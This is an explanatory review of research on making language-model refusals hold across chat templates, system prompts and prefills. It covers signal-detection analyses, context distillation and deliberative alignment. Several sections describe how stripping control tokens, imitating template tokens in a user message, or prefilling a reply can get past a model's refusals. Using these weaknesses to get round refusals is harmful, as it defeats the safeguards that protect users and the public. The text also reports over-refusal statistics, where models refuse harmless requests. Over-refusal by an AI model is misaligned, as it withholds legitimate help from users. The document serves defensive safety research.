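# Training language models to refuse harmful requests whatever the chat template, system prompt or prefill

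## Chat templates, system prompts and prefills, and how refusals come to depend on them

A chat model is a language model trained to reply to messages. This training also teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and developers usually test these refusals in one standard setup. Other people run the model in different setups. A business puts its own instructions before the conversation, a programmer writes the first words of the reply, and someone who has downloaded the model formats the conversation differently. After any of these changes, the model may answer a harmful request that it refused in the standard setup, even if the request is worded identically.

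A model's deployment configuration is everything around the user's request that whoever runs the model can set. The parts that matter here are the chat template, the system prompt and any prefilled text. Each enters at a different step in turning the user's words into the text the model reads.

### From a request to a sequence of tokens

Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, the word fragments and special symbols in its vocabulary. Software therefore first has to convert a conversation into one such sequence. It starts from a list of messages, each labeled with a role: "user" for the person talking to the model, "assistant" for the model, or "system" for directions on how the model should act. The chat template is the fixed pattern that turns this list into text, with special tokens to show where each turn begins and ends and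 whose turn it is.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write the result for a single question as

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

Here ⊕ joins two pieces of text, b and e open and close a turn, r₁ and r₂ are the role labels of the user and the model, and m is the customer's question. The sequence ends just after r₂, leaving the model's turn open and empty, so the natural continuation is a reply. Hugging Face warns that without the tokens that open the model's turn, the model may continue the customer's message instead.

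The phone company is the operator, the business that deploys the model. Its instructions, such as to answer only questions about its products, form the system prompt, which normally comes before the user's turn. The operator can also get every reply in the data format JSON by supplying the reply's opening bracket, which is called a prefill. The prefill goes directly after r₂, and nothing in the sequence distinguishes it from a token the model wrote. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefills for fixed formats and for keeping the model in character during role-play.

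With reasoning models, a prefill can also go in the reasoning trace, which the model writes before its final answer and which the template puts in its own block. In Hugging Face's software, prefilling the answer closes that block before the model starts writing, so the model cannot add reasoning to it. Prefilling the trace leaves the block open, and the model continues reasoning from the prefilled text.

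Chat templates can differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base model. Hugging Face's guide shows two such models with different control tokens, and says that using the wrong tokens makes performance drastically worse. OpenAI likewise warns that its open gpt-oss models will not work correctly in any format but their own, which has separate system and developer messages and a separate channel for reasoning. Altering the template can therefore damage a model's useful answers as well as its refusals.

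The customer in the app normally controls only m. The operator writes the system prompt and, where the provider allows it, the prefill, while the provider controls the template. Anthropic uses "operators" to mean those who build on its programming interface, as distinct from end users and Anthropic itself. Anyone who has the model's weights controls the system prompt, prefill and template.

Some providers have begun to stop accepting prefills. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that Claude Opus 4.6, from February, does not support prefilled replies, that Claude Fable 5, from June, returns an error for them, and that Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, can also return an error. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study that included eight commercial models, had named user-defined reply openings as a safety risk in January. Removing the feature helps only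 when people use the model through a provider, so a model whose weights can be downloaded has to be trained to refuse even when its reply is prefilled.

Chat templates also don't reliably separate the user's text from the operator's. Jiang and colleagues point out that users don't have to follow the template that the model follows, and that many models do not check whether a message follows it. A user who knows the template can imitate parts of it inside an ordinary message.

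### How developers train a model to refuse

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual ingredients: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects inputs x with desired replies y, and adjusts the model π to make those replies more probable, token by token. The quantity to minimise is

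loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

For a harmful x, the desired reply is a refusal.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, so it needs no example replies. A reward model (a second network trained on human preferences) or a fixed rule scores them, and training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimisation has a similar aim but uses pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model.

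KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two next-token distributions p and q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when p and q agree, and large when p favours tokens that q makes improbable. Developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward, which keeps the model close to the version it started from. It also appears in knowledge distillation, where a small "student" model learns to match the token probabilities of a larger "teacher".

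### Why a refusal can stay tied to its setup

Suppose every safety example uses the same template and system prompt and starts from an empty reply, a configuration we can call k₀. Model A refuses all harmful requests, while model B refuses them only under k₀. Because every safety example uses k₀, the two models can assign identical probabilities to every token in the training data, and their losses are then identical too. Reinforcement learning doesn't penalise model B either if the model writes all its practice replies under k₀, because A and B receive the same rewards and KL penalties.

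Safety training is unlikely to close the gap for prefills unless it targets them. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give two reasons in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which found that most of the effect of safety training is in the first few tokens of a reply. First, people who write example replies would find it unnatural to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Second, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer during reinforcement learning, so it is almost never punished for continuing one.

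All this makes model B possible, and tests by Jiang and colleagues suggest that many real training runs end up near it, though how near varies widely. They put 520 harmful instructions to Llama 3 8B (Meta's openly available chat model) in its normal template, and a judge model rated none of the answers harmful. When they removed all the control tokens, the judge rated 50.0% of the answers harmful. For the older Llama 2 7B, the share rose from 0.0% to 12.7%.

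Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, looked for refusals' dependence on the chat template in the internal activations of six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They focused on the template tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. In these models each token can draw only on tokens before it, so only the template tokens after a request can carry information about whether it is harmful. The researchers ran a harmful request through the model and replaced its activations with those from a harmless request of the same length, either at the positions of the request or at the positions of the template. Replacing them at the template positions raised the chance of compliance significantly more than replacing them at the request positions.

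*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a related pattern in a wider set of models, including DeepSeek and gpt-oss. A simple linear test on the activations at the tokens that open the assistant's turn separates harmful from harmless cases. The two results explain how changing those tokens could disturb a refusal even when the request stays the same. They don't quite prove that refusals are fragile, because the information has to gather somewhere before the reply starts, and the last few positions are an obvious place.

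There is also evidence that training attaches behaviour to incidental features. In one experiment, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) added the same polite, neutral phrase to the start of every reply in a safety-training set and changed nothing else. The resulting model refused more harmless requests than a model trained without the phrase. The phrase was in the reply, not the template, but in both cases it looks as though a feature that accompanies every refusal in training can become a trigger for refusing.

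In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled small chat models on ordinary instructions with no safety content, once in the models' chat template and once as raw text, and then tested all the models in the chat template. The small Gemma model complied with 16.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench before distillation, 51.4% after distillation in the chat template, and 19.2% after distillation on raw text. Its usefulness score rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the chat template, but only to 23.6 with raw text. The simplest explanation is that much of what the model learned, good and bad, was tied to the format it was trained in. The researchers instead conclude that raw text preserves safety. They argue that weaker instruction-following cannot explain the result, but their counterexample compares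 two different training methods, so it does not settle the point.

### What configuration-invariant refusal means

Take a set K of configurations. For each configuration k in K, let R(k) be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F(k) the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The model has configuration-invariant refusal over K, within tolerances ε and δ, if

min R(k) ≥ 1 − ε and max F(k) ≤ δ, over all k in K.

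When both conditions hold, R can differ between any two configurations by at most ε and F by at most δ, so the model behaves about the same in all of them.

The definition uses the worst case because an average can hide one very weak configuration, which is the one someone seeking harmful answers would choose. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) similarly argues that small changes in wording can break a refusal while the aggregate rate still looks good.

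Some made-up figures illustrate why both halves are necessary. In cells with three numbers, these are for the standard setup, an altered template and a prefill, in that order.

| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Lowest | Harmless requests refused (%) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 |
| Answers everything | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
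| Refuses reliably only in the standard setup | 98 / 50 / 30 | 30 | 4 / 3 / 2 | 4 |
| Meets the definition at ε = δ = 10% | 96 / 95 / 94 | 94 | 5 / 6 / 6 | 6 |

The model that refuses everything is perfectly invariant and has a perfect score on harmful requests. It is also useless.

Operators may legitimately change some of a model's behaviour, and the model is then right to change its refusals to match. OpenAI's rules for its own models separate a small set of hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from a larger set of adjustable defaults. It is sensible to require that refusals stay the same across templates, system prompts and prefills when a request falls under the hard rules. A test that also includes requests governed by the defaults will count obedience to a legitimate operator as a failure.

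A minimum is also a noisy statistic. Suppose a model's true refusal rate on harmful requests is 95% in each of ten configurations, and a tester draws a fresh sample of 100 requests for each. The lowest of the ten measured rates will typically be near 92% by chance alone, and testing more configurations would lower it further.

The choice of K matters most. A model trained on ten templates may meet the definition on those ten and fail on others. Developers need it to refuse in new configurations too, since operators will write system prompts that nobody anticipated. An unseen system prompt from the same source as the training prompts is a mild test, and a prefill is a much harder one for a model whose training varied only the system prompt. No finite test covers every configuration, so any claim of invariance must specify K.

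### How researchers measure it

The most common metric is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer under a given condition. Some studies instead report a safety score, the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge rates safe. The two add up to 100% when the judge and requests are the same. Neither is exactly a refusal rate, because a vague or confused answer can be safe without being a refusal.

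The measured attack success rate can depend heavily on how answers are scored. Jiang and colleagues scored answers both by searching for stock refusal phrases and by asking a judge model whether the content was harmful. For the Vicuna model with its control tokens removed, the attack success rate was 90.6% by phrase search and 40.4% by the judge model. Altered formats may well produce many answers that neither refuse nor help, and a phrase search counts all of them as successful attacks.

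Three tests come up often:

- HarmBench is a broad collection of harmful requests that comes with its own judge.
- StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, as well as whether the model refused, so an empty show of compliance earns little.
- XSTest measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes its make-up as 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording.

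A low attack success rate means little without the over-refusal rate for the same configuration. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, found that Llama models from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B complied with fewer than 0.12% of harmful requests on one test, while their over-refusal rate rose from 6.62% to 8.61%. Changing the configuration can shift both rates together, and changing the system prompt tends to do so. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that system prompts affect how readily a model refuses more than how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

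## How far system prompts move refusals in thirteen models

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Mohan Gupta and Sandy Tanwisuth counted how often thirteen models refused the same user requests under different system prompts. A system prompt can make a model refuse more harmful requests either by helping it tell them from harmless ones or by making it more likely to refuse any request. The refusal rate on harmful requests can rise equally in both cases, but in the second the model also refuses more harmless requests.

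### Discriminability and refusal criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these two effects. It assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when this amount passes a threshold. Harmful requests give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold produces some errors. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The refusal criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Both follow from two observed rates:

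d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the hit rate, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. FA is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless requests that it refuses. For a configuration k, these are the R(k) and F(k) defined earlier. The function z(p) gives the point on the standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

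Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Then d′ = 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56, and c = 0, because the model makes both kinds of error equally often. If c falls to −0.5 and d′ stays the same, the model becomes more inclined to refuse any request but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Then z(H) rises to 1.78 and z(FA) to −0.78, so the model refuses about 96% of harmful requests and 22% of harmless ones.

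### Seventy-two prompts for the same requests

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote eight families of system prompt, each with its own priority: answering, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, obeying higher-ranking instructions, distrusting quoted text, giving safe help, or treating supplied text as material to process. Each family has three wordings at each of three levels of clarity, for a total of 72 prompts. A vague "refuse" prompt contains only an instruction to put safety first. An explicit one specifies what to refuse, and the most detailed kind adds a fallback for unclear cases.

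The researchers tested ten models with downloadable weights on 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest, 600 harmful and 250 harmless, under every system prompt. To save money, they gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each. In the first round of judging, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, sorted each response into one of six categories, and only those it labeled "refusal" counted as refusals.

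The researchers measured each factor's influence with partial η², which is the variation the factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the variation the statistical model leaves unexplained. The table gives the values for all the data, for the ten models with full data, and for all thirteen models on the same 28 requests.

| Data | Factor | Partial η² for c | Partial η² for d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
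| All thirteen models | Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| All thirteen models | Clarity | 0.188 | 0.014 |
| Ten models, 850 requests | Prompt family | 0.360 | 0.063 |
| Ten models, 850 requests | Clarity | 0.260 | 0.002 |
| Thirteen models, same 28 requests | Prompt family | 0.215 | 0.060 |
| Thirteen models, same 28 requests | Clarity | 0.098 | 0.013 |

All thirteen models refused more readily under "refuse" prompts, where the criterion averaged 0.302, than under "answer" prompts, where it averaged 0.553. Clearer prompts also lowered the criterion, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for those with a fallback, but did not significantly affect discriminability.

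These shifts are moderate. For a model with the average d′ of about 2.37, moving c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. Discriminability also varied slightly, averaging 2.46 under "answer" prompts and 2.25 under "evidence" prompts. That gap of 0.21 in d′ moves z(H) and z(FA) by about 0.1 each, in opposite directions, while the gap of 0.25 in c moves both by 0.25. By that measure, the largest reported effect on the criterion is about two and a half times the largest on discriminability.

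The average also hides the fact that effects on discriminability differed in direction between models. The statistical analysis assumes that a prompt family has the same effect on every model, so if a prompt improved one model's judgement and worsened another's, most of that difference would appear as unexplained variation. An operator who uses a single model therefore can't assume that a new prompt will leave that model's judgement unchanged.

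Earlier work found a similar pattern inside the models. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested eight chat models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions with closely matched wording, with and without safety prompts. The models' activations already separated the two groups without a safety prompt. Adding one did not noticeably improve the separation, but it moved both groups in a direction associated with refusal. The published refusal rates for Vicuna fit this well. Adding Llama 2's official safety prompt raised them from 79% to 95% on harmful questions and from 1% to 8% on harmless ones. By the formulas above, d′ barely changed, from 3.13 to 3.05, while c fell from 0.76 to −0.12.

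### What discriminability allows

The choice of model affected discriminability (partial η² = 0.914) and the criterion (partial η² = 0.942) far more than the prompt did. Average discriminability (d′) ranged from 0.98 for a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Llama 70B to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The DeepSeek figure may be too low because the researchers cut responses off at 512 tokens and this is a reasoning model.

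A model with a low d′ cannot achieve configuration-invariant refusal at strict tolerances. With ε and δ both at 10%, a model must refuse at least 90% of harmful requests and at most 10% of harmless ones, which requires a d′ of at least 2.56 in every configuration. Seven of the thirteen models averaged less than that, so each of them must miss the standard under at least one prompt, whatever its criterion for refusing.

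A model with better judgement, meaning a higher d′, can respond more to different prompts and still meet the standard. With a d′ of exactly 2.56, its criterion c must stay at zero under every prompt. Above that, c can vary within a range of width d′ − 2.56. To meet the standard despite the average gap of 0.25 between "refuse" and "answer" prompts, a model would need a d′ of about 2.81 and a range of c centred on zero.

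### How much of the shift is a defect

The prompts asked for different behaviour, so some of the shift is obedience, which is no defect where operators may adjust refusals.

The "answer" prompts with a fallback still tell the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, and the matching "refuse" prompts still tell it to go ahead with harmless analysis of unsafe content. An obedient model would therefore treat clear cases the same way under both and change its behavior mainly on borderline ones. The analysis pools clear and borderline requests, so it can't show how much of the shift in refusals comes from obedience.

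None of the 72 prompts contained instructions to abandon safety rules, and none resembled the phone company's instructions to stick to its products. The results therefore cover only well-meant safety instructions, and a hostile operator could probably move refusals further. The researchers also kept each model's standard chat template and used no prefills.

The scoring also makes these results harder to interpret. If a model declines a harmful request but offers a safe alternative, the response counts as "safe help", not refusal. If it asks a question instead of refusing, the response counts as "clarification". Across all the tests, including some on conflicting instructions, "clarify" prompts raised the share of clarifying responses from 32.3% to 47.4%. The slightly lower discriminability under these prompts may therefore be partly due to models asking questions in response to harmful requests.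 A positive c also doesn't prove that a model gives out harmful help too freely, because safe help and clarification don't count as refusals.

The judge saw the response but not the request. One human rater checked 105 responses from the three frontier models and chose the same category as the automated process for 68.6% of them. Agreement was especially poor on safe help, at 5 of 27. But at least 19 of the 33 disagreements were between two categories that both count as non-refusal, so the two agreed on whether a response was a refusal at least 87% of the time. The check covered none of the ten open-weight models.

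The individual scores and ranking of the three frontier models are unreliable because their samples are small. Only eight of the 28 shared requests were harmful, so one changed refusal moves a prompt's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. The main conclusion doesn't depend on these models, because the ten models with full data show an even wider gap between the effects on c and d′.

The formulas also assume that the evidence from harmful and harmless requests is equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that this assumption failed on factual questions, especially for instruction-tuned models. Equal spreads give a line with a slope of 1 when z(H) is plotted against z(FA), but the instruction-tuned models had slopes of 0.52 to 0.63. With a slope of 0.6, a pure threshold shift that raised z(FA) by 0.25 would raise z(H) by only 0.15, and the formula would show a drop of 0.10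 in d′. If refusals follow the same pattern, some of the small changes in discriminability are really changes in the criterion.

### Whether safety tuning makes refusals less sensitive to the prompt

Llama 2 showed the effect despite its heavy safety training. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, its 7B version complied with none of the harmful questions, with or without a safety prompt, but Llama 2's official prompt raised its refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, found the same in the 70B version, which fully refused 14% of safe requests without its original system prompt and 38% with it. Tests that used only harmful requests would have missed this, because a model that already refuses all of them can't refuse more.

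Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, fine-tuned distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on 15,000 reasoning traces that end in refusals, with no harmless requests in the training set. Fine-tuning raised the 8B model's full refusals on XSTest from 24.5% to 87.0% for unsafe requests and from 6.8% to 35.6% for safe ones. Its d′ rose from 0.80 to 1.50 and its c fell from 1.09 to −0.38, so the model got better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, but its readiness to refuse changed much more. After fine-tuning, the 7B model refused 98.0% of unsafe requests and 88.8% of safe ones, and its d′ had fallen slightly.

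These figures show the effect of tuning, not of system prompts. In an informal test, safety prompts changed the over-refusal of the tuned 8B model less than that of a DeepSeek model without the tuning. This is weak evidence of stability, because the two had different base models and the tuned one refused 98% to 100% of the harder harmless requests, which left almost no room for an increase. Percentages also understate changes near the ceiling, where going from 98% to 99.5% takes the same shift in z as going from 50% to 70%.

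*PsychoSafe* offers a better comparison because Barmina and colleagues tested the same models before and after tuning, with and without a safety prompt. They fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models, without a system prompt, on supportive refusals in five areas, such as self-harm and weapons. On SORRY-Bench, the tuned 27B model complied with 0.0% of harmful requests whether it had no system prompt, a generic one or their own safety prompt. The untuned model complied with 13.2% to 17.1%, depending on the prompt. On this test, tuning seems to have removed the system prompt's effect on compliance.

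XSTest gives a different result. The refusal rates below include partial refusals, and d′ and c follow from them by the formulas above.

| Model | Safety prompt | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, original | No | 59.0 | 13.2 | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| 27B, original | Yes | 78.5 | 24.0 | 1.50 | −0.04 |
| 27B, tuned | No | 17.0 | 3.6 | 0.84 | 1.38 |
| 27B, tuned | Yes | 26.5 | 9.2 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
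| 35B, original | No | 59.5 | 13.6 | 1.34 | 0.43 |
| 35B, original | Yes | 67.0 | 27.6 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 35B, tuned | No | 19.0 | 5.6 | 0.71 | 1.23 |
| 35B, tuned | Yes | 41.0 | 18.8 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The safety prompt changed the tuned 27B model's refusal rate by about half as many percentage points as the original's. But the tuned model started from much lower refusal rates, where the same shift in the refusal threshold, or criterion, changes fewer answers. The prompt lowered its criterion by about 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the original, a difference well within sampling error. It lowered the 35B model's criterion by about 0.7 after tuning, compared with 0.35 before. Tuning did not clearly make either model less sensitive to the prompt, and it may have made the 35B model more sensitive.

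The researchers attribute the low XSTest refusal rates to the narrow training data. This may not fully explain them, since SORRY-Bench also covers many topics outside the five areas, and the two tests used different judges. The same judge scored every XSTest row, so comparing prompts within XSTest is more reliable than comparing XSTest with SORRY-Bench.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training can shift a model's criterion without improving its judgement. The researchers made four models readier to say that using a tool was warranted by adding a fixed direction to their activations, then trained the unmodified models to match those answers. The criterion shifted in all four, though in one the shift fell just short of significance, and discriminability did not change significantly in any. Training on correct answers raised discriminability, and accuracy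 on held-out questions rose by 17 to 24 points, but the gain did not carry over to other tests. If refusals work the same way, training a model to imitate its own answers under a safety prompt will mostly make it readier to refuse.

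## Training the effect of a safety prompt into the model

A safety prompt makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, but an operator can leave it out. Context distillation is meant to keep the effect without the prompt. The developer generates answers with the prompt in place, then trains the model to give the same answers without it.

### The procedure

Let s be the safety prompt, x a request, p₀ the model before this training and π the model during it.

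1. The developer puts s before a harmful request x and samples an answer y from p₀(y | s, x).
2. A judge or reward model scores the answers, and the developer discards the poor ones.
3. The developer deletes s, which leaves pairs of x and y.
4. Supervised fine-tuning makes y more probable given x alone.

If the developer skips the filtering, the average loss over the sampled answers is

E[−log π(y | x)] = KL(p₀(· | s, x) ‖ π(· | x)) + constant

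The constant measures the randomness of the prompted model's answers, which training π does not change. Lowering the loss therefore brings π without the prompt closer to the original model with the prompt. If the answers are filtered, π instead learns to imitate only the prompted answers that passed the filter.

Meta's researchers gave an example in *Llama 2* (2023), their report on the model family of that name.

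| Stage | Text before the request | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the answer | A description of a knowledgeable, empathetic assistant that avoids harmful content | Write a silly guide to convince someone that the moon landing was faked | A refusal to promote misinformation, with an offer of other help |
| Training | None | The same | The same |

The example also shows a risk of the method. A request for a silly guide to a faked moon landing may well be a joke, but the model learns to refuse it even without a safety prompt.

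### From a general assistant to Llama 2

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced context distillation at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations, totalling about 4,600 words, with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They minimised the same KL divergence, but over text from a large general corpus instead of answers to harmful requests.

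They also explained why fine-tuning on the prompt itself would not have the same effect as distillation. Distillation trains the model to behave as it does when given the prompt, whereas fine-tuning on the prompt changes what text the model predicts in general. For example, a language model given the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list does not predict 64 at the start of a new text, though it will continue the counting pattern if someone begins it.

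None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Even so, both the prompt and its distilled version made the models' text less toxic, by similar amounts in the larger models. Human raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost some of the prompt's benefit. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) later presented the technique as a general way to teach a model instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning.

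Meta applied this method to safety in 2023, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its researchers built short safety prompts from templates, using adjectives such as "responsible" and "wise". For requests in a known risk category, they also tried a longer prompt that outlined how to answer that kind of request.

They soon found that the prompt could make answers worse. When the model already answered a harmful request well, adding the prompt often produced a vaguer reply, full of generic concerns. Distilling on ordinary helpful requests led to more false refusals. The researchers therefore used only adversarial requests, and let a safety reward model r choose among the results. If y₀ is the answer without the prompt and yₛ the answer with it, they kept yₛ for training only when

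r(x, yₛ) > r(x, y₀)

A generic safety prompt raised reward-model scores, and a prompt with an answer outline raised them further. Scores improved most on requests where the original answer had scored badly, and often fell where it had scored well. Some of this pattern would appear without any safety prompt, because a second attempt after an unusually bad answer tends to score higher.

These scores are weak evidence about the finished model because they come from answers written with the prompt present. They reflect the quality of the training examples more than the model's behaviour after training. The researchers also used a safety reward model both to select answers and to measure the improvement, and they did not report how much distillation alone reduced harmful answers.

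The figures on false refusals cover Llama 2's safety training as a whole. The model trained on all the safety data wrongly refused about 0.05% of requests in the *Llama 2* helpfulness tests. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline requests that were harmless but written to look dangerous, such as one asking how to make a sweet called Christmas Crack.

Meta did not rely on distillation to replace the prompt. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) notes that Meta ran all the evaluations in its technical report with a safety prompt, which later became the default in its official code. That prompt also still strongly affected the trained model, as Zheng and colleagues showed in tests on harmless questions.

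### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) applied a similar idea to reasoning models. OpenAI starts with a model trained only to be helpful. For each conversation, it puts the relevant part of its written safety policy in the system prompt, and the model writes a reasoning trace z that refers to the policy, followed by an answer y. A reward model with access to the policy filters the results. OpenAI then deletes the system prompt and fine-tunes the model to minimise

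−log π(z, y | x)

Llama 2 learned from the safety prompt only through its effect on the answers. Here the traces also contain the policy's content, so the model learns to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before it answers. A final stage of reinforcement learning uses the same reward model to improve that reasoning.

OpenAI trained its o-series models, including o1, this way. In o1's system card, OpenAI (2024) reported that o1 avoided unsafe output on 92% of a difficult set of harmful requests, compared with 71.3% for the earlier GPT-4o. On harmless requests from XSTest, o1 complied with 94% and GPT-4o with 92.4%. Making a model refuse more readily could not by itself improve both figures.

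Unlike GPT-4o, o1 also reasons before answering, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. An earlier version, o1-preview, did better than o1 on both tests, at 93.4% and 97.6%. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the attacks in OpenAI's tests were designed against models without this training, so attacks aimed at o1's reasoning might work better.

### What happened when others tried it

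OpenAI did not publish its policies or training examples, so outside researchers had to write their own. *STAIR* (2025) tested a simplified version of OpenAI's method as a comparison for its own. It gave reasoning models some safety policies, kept the responses that ended in successful refusals, and fine-tuned the models on those responses, without reinforcement learning.

For a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Llama 8B, the safety score on plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT rose from 0.56 to 0.98, where 1 is best. Accuracy on school mathematics barely changed. When an attacking model rephrased the requests to get past refusals, the score rose only from 0.30 to 0.58. The researchers suggest that this improvement may have been limited because the models reasoned too weakly, the training examples were too simple, or the training lacked reinforcement learning, but their experiment does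 not show which explanation is correct.

*STAR-1* (2025) produced an open dataset of the same kind. Its researchers wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm, used GPT-4o to sort requests into these categories, and gave DeepSeek-R1 the matching policy when it wrote a reasoning trace and answer for each request. They selected about 1,000 of the 41,000 examples. Training on these improved safety by an average of 40% on four benchmarks and lowered performance on five reasoning tasks by an average of 1.1%.

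STAR-1 training can also make a model much more cautious, which those reasoning tasks did not show. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a small DeepSeek-R1 model before and after the training. Its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 36.4%. The trained model responded safely to every harmful request stated outright, but less reliably when it had to infer the harmful aim from fragments of a long text.

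A prompt can sometimes make a model about as safe as safety tuning does, with less over-refusal, but only while the prompt is present. In *Can we prompt our way to safety*, an experiment for a Harvard course, suitable system prompts brought an ordinary DeepSeek model within 5% of the safety-tuned RealSafe-R1's refusal rate on toxic requests, with two to ten times less over-refusal.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied how completely such training replaces a model's old behaviour. They fine-tuned six student models on policy-based reasoning from seven teachers. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. The most capable student lost 48% to 57% of its score on general tasks after learning from a weak teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

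The students were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had first produced an unsafe answer got safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe answers were closer to what the student would have written before training, in token probabilities and internal activations. Choosing the answer whose activations least resembled the original model's cut attack success rates by 28% to 35% on average across three tests, but also reduced general knowledge scores by 11%. Training had made the old behaviour less likely, but the students could still produce it even with the setup unchanged. A different system prompt might make it likely again, but the experiment did not test this.

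### Learning from the model's own answers

In the procedures above, the model learns from finished answers written with the prompt present. At deployment it has to continue its own text, which may contain mistakes that those answers never made. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, addressed this mismatch by letting the student write the answer without the prompt. A teacher that does see the prompt then assesses every token, and training minimises the average over positions t of

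KL(π(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | s, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

where p is the teacher. The two distributions have swapped places compared with the earlier formula. The student now pays a high price for tokens that the teacher finds improbable, but a low one for missing some of the teacher's alternatives.

In classifying harmful content, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 70.7% to 79.6%. The older method reached 77.2%, and the untrained model with the prompt reached 75.3%. Compared with the older method, accuracy was about one point higher for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.2 points lower for Llama 3.2 3B.

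*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang et al., 2026) applies the same approach to refusals. The researchers give a strong model a safety policy and have it generate requests that violate the policy. They then select the requests where the policy changes the student's behaviour most. To find them, they compare the average log-probability per token that the student gives to its own answer and to the policy-guided answer. A large gap means that the student gives high probability to an answer the policy would change. Selecting requests this way instead of at random raised the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, from 74% to 88%.

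The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 7B. Fortress is a second set of adversarial requests, and the XSTest column counts every harmless request that did not get a full answer.

| Version | Attack success, WildJailbreak (%) | Attack success, Fortress (%) | Harmless not fully answered, XSTest (%) | Mathematics score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 61.0 | 5.6 | 53.4 |
| Policy in the system prompt | 33.3 | 43.2 | 14.8 | 54.2 |
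| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.7 | 17.8 | 18.4 | 40.4 |
| PolicyAlign | 12.4 | 15.4 | 11.2 | 54.2 |

The trained model was safer without the policy than the original model was with it. One likely reason is that the teacher was a running average of the student, so it also improved during training. The weak result for supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the example answers came from another model, and imitating unfamiliar writing may have caused much of the loss in mathematical ability.

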